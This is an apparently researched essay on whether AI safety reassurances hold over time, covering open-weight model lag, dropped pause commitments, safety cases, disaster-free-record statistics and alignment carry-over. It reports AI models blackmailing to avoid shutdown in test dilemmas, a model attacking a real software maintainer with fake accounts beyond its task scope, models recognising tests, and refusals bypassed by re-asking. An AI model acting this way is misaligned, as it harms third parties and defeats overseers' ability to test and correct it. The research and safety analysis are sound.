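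In July OpenAI announced that it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as High in biological and chemical risk. This does not refute the trial, because the trial measured what beginners achieved, while OpenAI's rating is a decision about which safeguards to use. OpenAI had already given some models that rating in 2025, so a High rating and a trial that found no benefit can apply to models of about the same age.

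The trial is good evidence about beginners using models from mid-2025. To extend its finding to GPT-5.6, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with newer models or show that the main obstacle is manual skill, which better advice does little to improve. The margin formula can't replace that evidence, because there is no agreed measure of how much more help a beginner would need from AI or how fast that help is growing.

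### When an open-weight model catches up

A finding that safeguards work applies only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

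In AISI's tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

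How long a safeguard protects the public thus depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, using a different index of overall ability, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

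The lag is probably longer in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but on the simulated networks it only matched a closed model released seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap may be narrowing, but AISI has run too few tests on the networks to be sure.

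The lag can be added to the margin calculation. If L is the lag in months, an ability becomes available without enforceable safeguards after about

d × log₂(M) + L months

With a fourfold margin, a doubling time of four months and open-weight models six and a half months behind closed ones, closed models would reach the threshold after eight months and open-weight models after fourteen and a half. Defenders with access to the closed models could use the months in between to find and repair weaknesses.

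If open-weight models matched the abilities that GPT-6.2 Astra showed on Zero Energy six to seven months after its release, they would do so between mid-May and mid-June 2027. It could easily take longer, because open-weight developers may struggle to repeat a sudden jump, and AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether they will. The price of running the models is unlikely to be a safeguard for long. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

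### Promises to pause

Some reassurances rely on a promise about what a developer will do when a safety margin runs out. Anthropic had committed to holding back more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argued that a company that fell behind would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models.

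Anyone who in 2025 counted on Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors did, was relying on a reassurance that lasted only until February 2026. There may have been a good reason to change the policy, since a company that stops alone gives up influence and may not delay a dangerous ability by much.

Outsiders have little basis for forecasting when a company will abandon a promise, because promises have no doubling time to extrapolate from and one that has held for years can end the day a board votes. The pressure to abandon a promise to pause does grow predictably, since a company gives up little by keeping it while its models are far below the threshold and much more as they approach it. The promise is therefore most likely to fail at about the time when "the model is not capable enough" also stops being true, so two reassurances that look separate may fail together. A company can revise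 its own policy whenever it chooses, but it would have more to lose by breaking a promise that outsiders could enforce through a law or contract.

### Safety cases with an expiry date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It offers a way to include a finding's limits in the finding itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* divides a safety case into four parts: the scope in which it applies, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that the system meets them, and the evidence for those arguments.

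In the paper's illustration, the scope includes who can use the model, how the developer trained it and what monitoring is in place. The objective is to keep the chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The developer assumes some improvement after release and allows a buffer for one year of expected progress in prompts and supporting software, as well as some further training of the model. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

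Because the trigger is the amount of improvement, a one-year buffer may not last a year. If a developer expects ability to double every eight months and it actually doubles every 4.7, as happened with AISI's estimates for hacking, the buffer runs out after about seven months. The developer will notice only if it keeps testing the released model with the best available tools. Setting a calendar date for review would help in case nobody keeps up that testing.

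The paper also treats a system as unsafe until someone makes a convincing case that it is safe. It follows that if a case expires and the developer has no replacement, the developer should restrict or withdraw the system. Developers can't do either with an open-weight model once the weights are released, so its safety case would have to hold for as long as anyone might use a copy, including with tools that don't exist yet.

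Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare proposed safety cases for AI with practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and defence, where a safety case covers a system from the start of development until it goes out of service. They argue that the AI proposals focus too much on the decision to release. In aviation, engineers make an engine safe by reducing hazards throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety argument. A developer who can report only that it found no dangerous behaviour at release has much less to rely on when conditions change. The danger is "paper safety", where the safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made.

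Even a thorough safety case for an aircraft assumes that the certified design stays the same until its makers deliberately change it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) that a business using another company's model often can't ensure this, because the supplier may update the model without notice. They propose dynamic safety cases, which link each claim to current measurements. New test results, monitoring data and model versions would update the case automatically, independent reviewers would check it, and a public body could keep a register of approved versions.

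A dynamic case would shorten the time between a claim becoming false and somebody noticing. For example, the case could lapse the same day if refusals of dangerous requests fell below a set level. But it can only respond to what it measures, so a developer that monitors only its own model would miss a rival's release of an open-weight model with the same abilities. Lee and colleagues apply the approach to a government system for evaluating tenders, where failures are easier to observe and far less serious than the disasters AI developers have in mind.

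Critics doubt whether any safety case can give high assurance for a very capable system. A target risk of one in ten million per year is far too low for a developer to confirm by testing, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the argument. That argument would have to rule out both theft of the model by a hostile government and misuse by customers. It would also have to show that the system is not hiding harmful aims, which is difficult if the system can tell when it is being tested.

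Suppose all the evidence leaves a 2% chance that a system has such aims and would act on them, and the safety case allows a 0.1% risk of disaster. The developer must then show that controls such as monitoring would stop at least 95% of the disasters that would otherwise follow, even if the system tries to evade them. If the controls stop only 75%, the remaining risk is 0.5%, five times the limit.

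Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead of building safety cases. They reply that in established industries the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence of risk throughout development. This supports using safety cases but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Other industries have long used safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they are. The paper recommends that developers adopt them, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

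## What does a period without disaster prove?

People have used AI widely since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and in that time no AI system has caused a catastrophe with mass casualties. Many people find this more reassuring than any laboratory test. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) makes a more careful version of this argument in reply to two publications that predicted superintelligent AI would destroy humanity or make it obsolete. El Louadi argues that none of the phenomena that would have to precede such a catastrophe appeared in 2023–2025. The simpler version only counts the years without a catastrophe, and statisticians can calculate how much evidence that count provides.

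### Three divided by the number of years

Suppose that disasters have a constant hazard rate of h per year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then e^(−ht). By the usual convention, a rate is too high to fit the record if it would have produced so quiet a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that still fits is therefore the one that makes this chance exactly 5%:

e^(−ht) = 0.05, so h = −ln(0.05) ÷ t ≈ 3/t

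Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

At the usual standard, four years without a disaster rule out only rates above 0.75 disasters a year. At that rate, the chance of a disaster within the next twelve months would be 53%, so the count alone can't rule out that a disaster next year is more likely than not. It would take about 28 years without a disaster to support the claim "90% safe for one year", about 300 to support "99% safe for one year", and about 3,000 to support "99% safe for ten years".

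The figure of 0.75 a year is the highest rate that the record fails to exclude, and such a bound can be far above any sensible estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from that knowledge, they put the bound at 0.11% and the best estimate at 0.022%.

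Smith and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three bound as the rate of false alarms, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of that rate. The bound was chosen to be cautious, but using it made the danger look smaller. Anyone who quotes 0.75 a year as the actual risk from AI makes the same mistake of treating a bound as an estimate.

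### How much depends on the starting belief

A Bayesian calculation gives a probability for the future instead of a bound. It starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate held before looking at the record, and updates it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked this out for computer programs that had run without failure. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, the updated belief after t quiet years has the density t·e^(−ht). Averaging the chance of s more quiet years over that belief gives

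chance of s more quiet years = t ÷ (t + s)

After four years without a disaster, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of avoiding one is 80% over the next year, 50% over the next four and 29% over the next ten. A quiet period of any length implies a 50% chance of another equally long. Reaching 99% for one year takes 99 quiet years, about a third as many as the rule of three requires, because the Bayesian calculation averages over the possible disaster rates, while the rule of three uses the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out.

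Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic. It treats a rate between 100 and 101 disasters a year as just as plausible as a rate between 0 and 1. There is no agreed neutral alternative. Another common choice, which gives more weight to low rates, would raise the 80% to 89% and the 29% to 53%. Winkler and colleagues found that supposedly neutral priors gave very different answers in medical examples with few patients and no events.

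A more realistic prior treats high rates as less likely than low ones. If the prior falls off exponentially as the rate rises and has a mean of 1/b per year, the chance of s more quiet years after t quiet years becomes (b + t) ÷ (b + t + s). This prior has the same effect as observing b extra quiet years.

| Belief before the record | Next year quiet, before | Next year quiet, after four quiet years | Next ten years quiet, before | Next ten years quiet, after four quiet years |
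|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | not defined | 80% | not defined | 29% |
| Average rate of 10% a year | 91% | 93% | 50% | 58% |
| Average rate of 1% a year | 99.01% | 99.05% | 90.9% | 91.2% |

Someone who began with an average risk estimate of 1% a year is almost as confident after the four quiet years as before. Such a person may be right, but little of that confidence comes from the four years. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example of a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million hours without failure, an observer in one of their cases must already have put that chance at 46% before the test began.

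Years without disaster are evidence against extreme warnings. If the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of four years without disaster would have been only 6%. At 10% a year it would have been 66%, and at 1% a year 96%. Someone who considered 1% and 10% equally likely in 2022 should now favour the lower figure by 59 to 41, which is a modest change.

### The limits engineers found first

By the early 1990s, aircraft makers were giving computers functions on which lives depended, and a catastrophic failure was supposed to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they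 ran 10,000 copies at once.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software before years of use. They found that combining other evidence, including good engineering practice, a developer's past successes and mathematical proof, helped but still fell far short. Western aviation regulators responded by requiring developers to follow demanding practices instead of asking for a statistical demonstration. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought that their message still held. Cheap computing had by then made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful.

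They also denied that they had ever set a fixed limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and on the claim. Testing can readily support modest claims. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that about 3,000 failure-free miles are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving vehicle fails less than once in a thousand miles. Claiming that its rate of fatal accidents is no worse than that of American drivers takes 275 million miles without a death.

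Prior knowledge can shorten or lengthen that distance. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few defensible beliefs and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with them. An assessor who was 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

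### A billion uses, one world

AI has a far larger record than any test fleet if we count uses instead of years. If a billion uses pass without a particular harm, the upper bound on the risk of that harm is three in a billion per use. Someone who used AI ten times a day for a year would then face a risk of at most about one in 90,000, which is strongly reassuring for that person.

It is a weak one for the world. Butler and Finelli's formula for the chance of at least one failure is

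1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

where p is the chance of failure per use, K is the number of uses per unit of time and t is the time. With p at three in a billion, another billion uses would bring a 95% chance of at least one failure.

The limits of a disaster-free record hardly matter for common failures, because developers can measure their rate directly. If an assistant gives a harmful answer once in a thousand uses, a billion uses produce about a million harmful answers. Developers can then see within days whether a correction worked, if someone detects and records the failures.

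Global disasters are different because a billion conversations are not a billion separate tests of whether AI will escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. Nearly all users mean no harm, and most use the same few models. If those models lack a dangerous ability, all their conversations will be uneventful for that same reason, which is little evidence that a new model with the ability would be safe.

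### A record that belongs to older models

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts road testing as evidence of a vehicle's reliability only if the test used the same version of the software. By that standard, most of the years without disaster since 2022 are evidence about AI models that developers have replaced.

An older version's record can still help if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles without a fatal accident, just enough to support the claim about American drivers, and the company then updates the software. If assessors are 99% sure the update did not make the car more dangerous, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a fatal accident to support the same claim. If they are only 80%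 sure, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original did. The original needed fewer because assessors strongly believed its design met a very high standard, whereas for the new version they have only the weaker assumption that it is no worse.

A longer record from an old setting removes only some of the doubt about a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the worst-case confidence that the vehicle meets its target from 84% to only about 90%, where it levels off. The remaining doubt is mostly about how the two settings compare.

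One could instead count models and treat each release as a trial, as Littlewood and Strigini do for methods of developing software. After n successes in n attempts, and with no prior knowledge, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a developer has released 20 models without a disaster, the next model has about a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that the next ten all do so is 21 ÷ 31, or 68%. These figures assume that the new models resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought this assumption was probably optimistic for ordinary software, and it seems more so for AI, since developers release new models largely because they can do things that the old ones could not.

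### When the risk does not stay constant

The same formula with years in place of uses, 1 − (1 − p)^T, relies on stationarity, the assumption that the process producing the events stays the same. If the hazard rate changes from year to year, the total risk depends on the sum of the yearly rates:

1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)

Suppose that the rate is 1% in the first year, and then falls by 30% a year, stays level or rises by 50% a year:

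| Period | Falling by 30% a year | Level | Rising by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 years | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 years | 2.7% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 9.5% | 68% |
| 25 years | 3.3% | 22% | almost 100% |

Over two years, the highest figure is about one and a half times the lowest, so a forecaster who is wrong about whether the risk is rising or falling will still be roughly right about its size. Over ten years, the highest is 21 times the lowest, and the forecast depends far more on how the rate changes than on its level today.

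The years without a disaster give almost no information about that change. Suppose the rate is 1% now and has followed one of the same three paths over the past four years. The chance of no disaster in that time would have been 90% if the rate had been falling, 96% if it had been level and 98% if it had been rising. The record fits a rising risk slightly better than a falling one, because a risk that rose to 1% was lower in the past. Butler and Finelli point out that if a system's chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more evidence than the already impractical amount needed for a constant chance.

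Better safeguards and more experienced users could lower the yearly risk from AI, while more capable models and more autonomy could raise it. Growth in use could also raise it, even if each use stayed equally safe. Suppose that use has doubled every year, so that the past four years contain 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of use and the coming year will contain 16. The formula t ÷ (t + s) gives an 80% chance of a quiet coming year if t and s count years (4 ÷ 5), but 48% if they count units of use (15 ÷ 31).

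In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) found the same effect in fleets of self-driving vehicles. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use before the risk of an accident exceeds an accepted limit. Accident-free use extends this horizon, but more slowly in calendar time if the fleet is expanding. They propose controlling how fast the fleet grows, an option AI developers also have.

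### When a quiet record is worth more

People who cite the years without disaster seldom rely on the number of years alone. They can also argue that engineers understand how the system works, and that someone notices and corrects its failures. If both are true, the record deserves much more weight than the rule of three implies.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explain how understanding the mechanism helps. Suppose that certifiers have examined an aircraft's software and give a probability P that it contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. If it does contain one, the chance of failure on each flight is q. The chance of n flights without failure is then

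P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as flights accumulate, but the first does not. If the certifiers are justifiably 99% sure there is no such fault, the chance of a clean record stays above 99% over any number of flights. If the hazard rate were constant instead, that chance would eventually fall towards zero. Strong grounds for thinking a failure can't happen could therefore support a reassurance that covers decades, as long as the design and the conditions of use stay the same.

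The certifiers' confidence may itself be misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments were badly wrong. Suppose that assessors are 99% sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight. If they are wrong, it could be as high as one in a thousand. The upper bound on the average risk is then

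0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is 10,000 times the claimed figure and comes almost entirely from the 1% doubt. Accident-free use gradually reduces that doubt. In another of their examples, assessors start 80% confident that the risk is at most one in 100,000, and need about 1,000 accident-free missions before they can believe even a bound of one in 10,000.

Aviation deals with this by extending its claims in stages. Test flights before certification might number only about 1,000, far too few to show that an aircraft type is safe over the hundreds of millions of flights it may make. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need confidence only for the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. They offered this as a theory of why certification works, and proposed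 asking certifiers whether it seemed plausible.

The method also requires people to look for more than accidents. Strigini (2025) wrote that "safe, surprise-free operation under strict monitoring will rightly reassure us". In aviation, crews and operators must report serious incidents, and investigators study them so that others can avoid a repeat. Accident rates have fallen for decades under this system. A year without near misses is much stronger evidence of safety than a year without crashes, because near misses are more common, so their absence would be more surprising if the system were unsafe.

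Near-miss reports need enough detail to show what kind of failure almost happened. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when records do not separate false alarms from missed dangers, even assessors who try to use the records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A record that counts only catastrophes has even less detail.

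Correcting faults also has diminishing returns, because developers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 time units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure at the first point and 70 times at the second. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Years of repairs can leave such faults in place, and a repair can introduce a new one.

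Layers of protection can also share weaknesses. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared weaknesses can stay hidden for a long time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system's three versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and testers who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

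In AI, the reply works best for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If a coding assistant sometimes deletes users' files, its developer can find the cause, limit the assistant's permissions and check whether the reports stop. A year without reports is then a good reason to expect another, at least while the assistant and its permissions stay the same.

This reasoning works much less well for a first catastrophe. Researchers do not understand the inner workings of large models well enough to give a high probability that no dangerous fault exists, and new models arrive within months. The first serious failure might also be irreversible, in which case its lessons would come too late. El Louadi's argument is stronger than a count of years without disaster because it is based on the absence of steps that would have to come before a catastrophe. But those steps can appear quickly,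 and by November 2026 some forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress. People who rely on the absence of warning signs would therefore have to check for them again with every major model, much as aircraft certifiers rely on each six months of flying to justify the next.

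## Does good behaviour in today's models carry over to later ones?

Many people are relaxed about AI because the systems they use behave well, which is a more direct reason than the absence of disasters. Today's models usually do what people ask, refuse most dangerous requests and give sensible answers about right and wrong. Researchers call this alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

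A good case for optimism starts with current models, which mostly follow instructions and respect human values even though developers have had only a few years of practice. Training methods are improving because developers find failures, work out their causes and change the training. Each generation of models can also help align the next by writing training data, searching for flaws and monitoring its successors. If all this is true, alignment could keep up with ability or even pull ahead of it.

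The people who train the models make the argument more cautiously. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's recent alignment training and are encouraged that their techniques "will continue to work for future Claude models", but they call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that this finding also applied to future models within a stated scope.

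Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from experience with earlier models that the models it covers are unlikely to have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment. Its three other arguments for this conclusion draw on experience with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained the models, and tests of the models themselves. In April, Anthropic (2026) had amended a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that some passages concerned failures like those it had already found, "not all future alignment risks".

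None of these statements covers ten years. To get from good behaviour today to good behaviour in a decade, one has to add several premises:

| Premise | For the next model | For the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal how a model behaves in real use | The model does not behave better because it recognises a test | This stays true of models that are far better at recognising tests |
| Good behaviour does not depend on lack of ability | The next model will not misbehave just because it can do more | Good behaviour survives every later gain in ability |
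| Training and uses stay similar | Developers change only some of the training and tools | Good behaviour survives kinds of training and work that do not exist yet |
| Evaluators recognise bad behaviour | Experts and AI graders can follow what the model did | Somebody can judge systems far more capable than the evaluators |
| Developers correct failures in time | The developer holds back a model that fails its tests | Every leading developer does so every time, and no failure is irreversible |

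A claim about a longer period also requires good behaviour to carry over from one generation of models to the next many times in a row. Suppose developers produce two generations a year, and each has a 95% chance of behaving as well as the one before. The chance that all 20 steps succeed in ten years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Raising that chance to 99% would require each step to succeed 99.95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody repairs a failure, so it is only a starting point for a forecast.

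### Training that carried over

The best evidence for the optimists comes from Anthropic's work on blackmail. In 2025 the company put AI models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI agent discovers that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided it completely, according to a company summary quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*.

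Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations. That had been enough while people mostly used models for chat, but it did not teach the models how to behave when they could use tools and act on their own. Good behaviour had therefore already failed to carry over once, when people started using AI differently.

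The researchers tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
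| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

The last result is the most encouraging because the training did not resemble the test. The model was trained to give advice, and it behaved better when it had to act. It also did best on a broader automated assessment, where training on test-like dilemmas had brought no improvement.

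Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on blackmail without that training. The broader assessment matters because the two models would have seemed equally trustworthy from their blackmail scores alone.

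In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

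Anthropic has applied these methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, which is good evidence that the next Claude will benefit too. But Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence of how well the methods work on larger ones. They also do not believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

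### The July 2026 incident

Less than three months after that work appeared, a newer Claude model, Claude Mythos 5, failed in a different way. AISI had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and safeguards against hacking off. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

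AISI and Anthropic both replayed the worst run many times without a real internet connection. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's results. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. That fell to 13% when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once an attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum kept the model going.

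AISI's results fit that explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before the model submitted its code. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

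When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 directly instead of letting it resume the task, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question, and it was clear in only three of the six models when they were simply asked whether the maintainer was real. Sensible answers in conversation are a large part of why today's AI seems trustworthy, but they are poor evidence of what a model will do in the middle of a long task.

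Newer Claude models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did much better in Anthropic's replays, beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs where it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

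| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
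| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5 behaved very differently from Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5.1 then changed in the opposite direction, so neither earlier model's behaviour would have been a good predictor of the next one's. Part of the first change may be an artefact, because Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its reasoning before the test ended. Each newer OpenAI model attempted the attack more often than the last.

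GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in 500 runs. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put its true rate below 0.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted delivery at more than ten times that rate. The bound may have been correct for GPT-5.5, but that model held back mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so its record was little evidence about a successor that could overcome them.

### When a model recognises the test

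The lower attack rates after Mythos 5 may mean that Anthropic made its models better behaved, or that the models became better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment.

Models had shown this kind of awareness before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested. In separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted.

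A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those, but attacks at a rate r in the rest. Then

observed attack rate = (1 − a) × r

If Mythos 5.1 had kept Mythos 5's 60% attack rate whenever it did not recognise a test, it would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs as tests to bring the observed rate down to 0.3%. That share is so high that some of the improvement is probably real. It is still possible, though, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

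Tests also provide less evidence when the model recognises them. If Opus 5.5 recognised a hypothetical 90% of its 300 runs as tests, only the other 30 would be informative. Seeing no attacks in those 30 would rule out only attack rates above about 10%, whereas seeing none in 300 informative runs would rule out rates above about 1%.

A model that thinks its situation is fake can also look worse in tests than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. But models can also wrongly believe that a situation is simulated. OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use, and Mythos 5 often justified its attack by insisting that a real maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model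 says the situation isn't real.

### Narrow training and new settings

Good behaviour can also depend on details that should not matter. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a dilemma about sabotaging cancer research and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved significantly more often when that AI was not called Claude. The researchers suspect that where safety training covers a situation poorly, a model falls back on what it learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction.

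Training on the constitution did not fully remove this weakness. Models still gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what they themselves think, and the gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster with more varied training, in which the researchers varied the instructions and added tools that the safety exercises did not require.

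These results support a claim about the next release if people use it in roughly the ways its developer trained it for. They give less support to a claim about the next ten years, because developers can't yet write exercises for kinds of work that nobody has given to AI.

### When evaluators cannot judge the work

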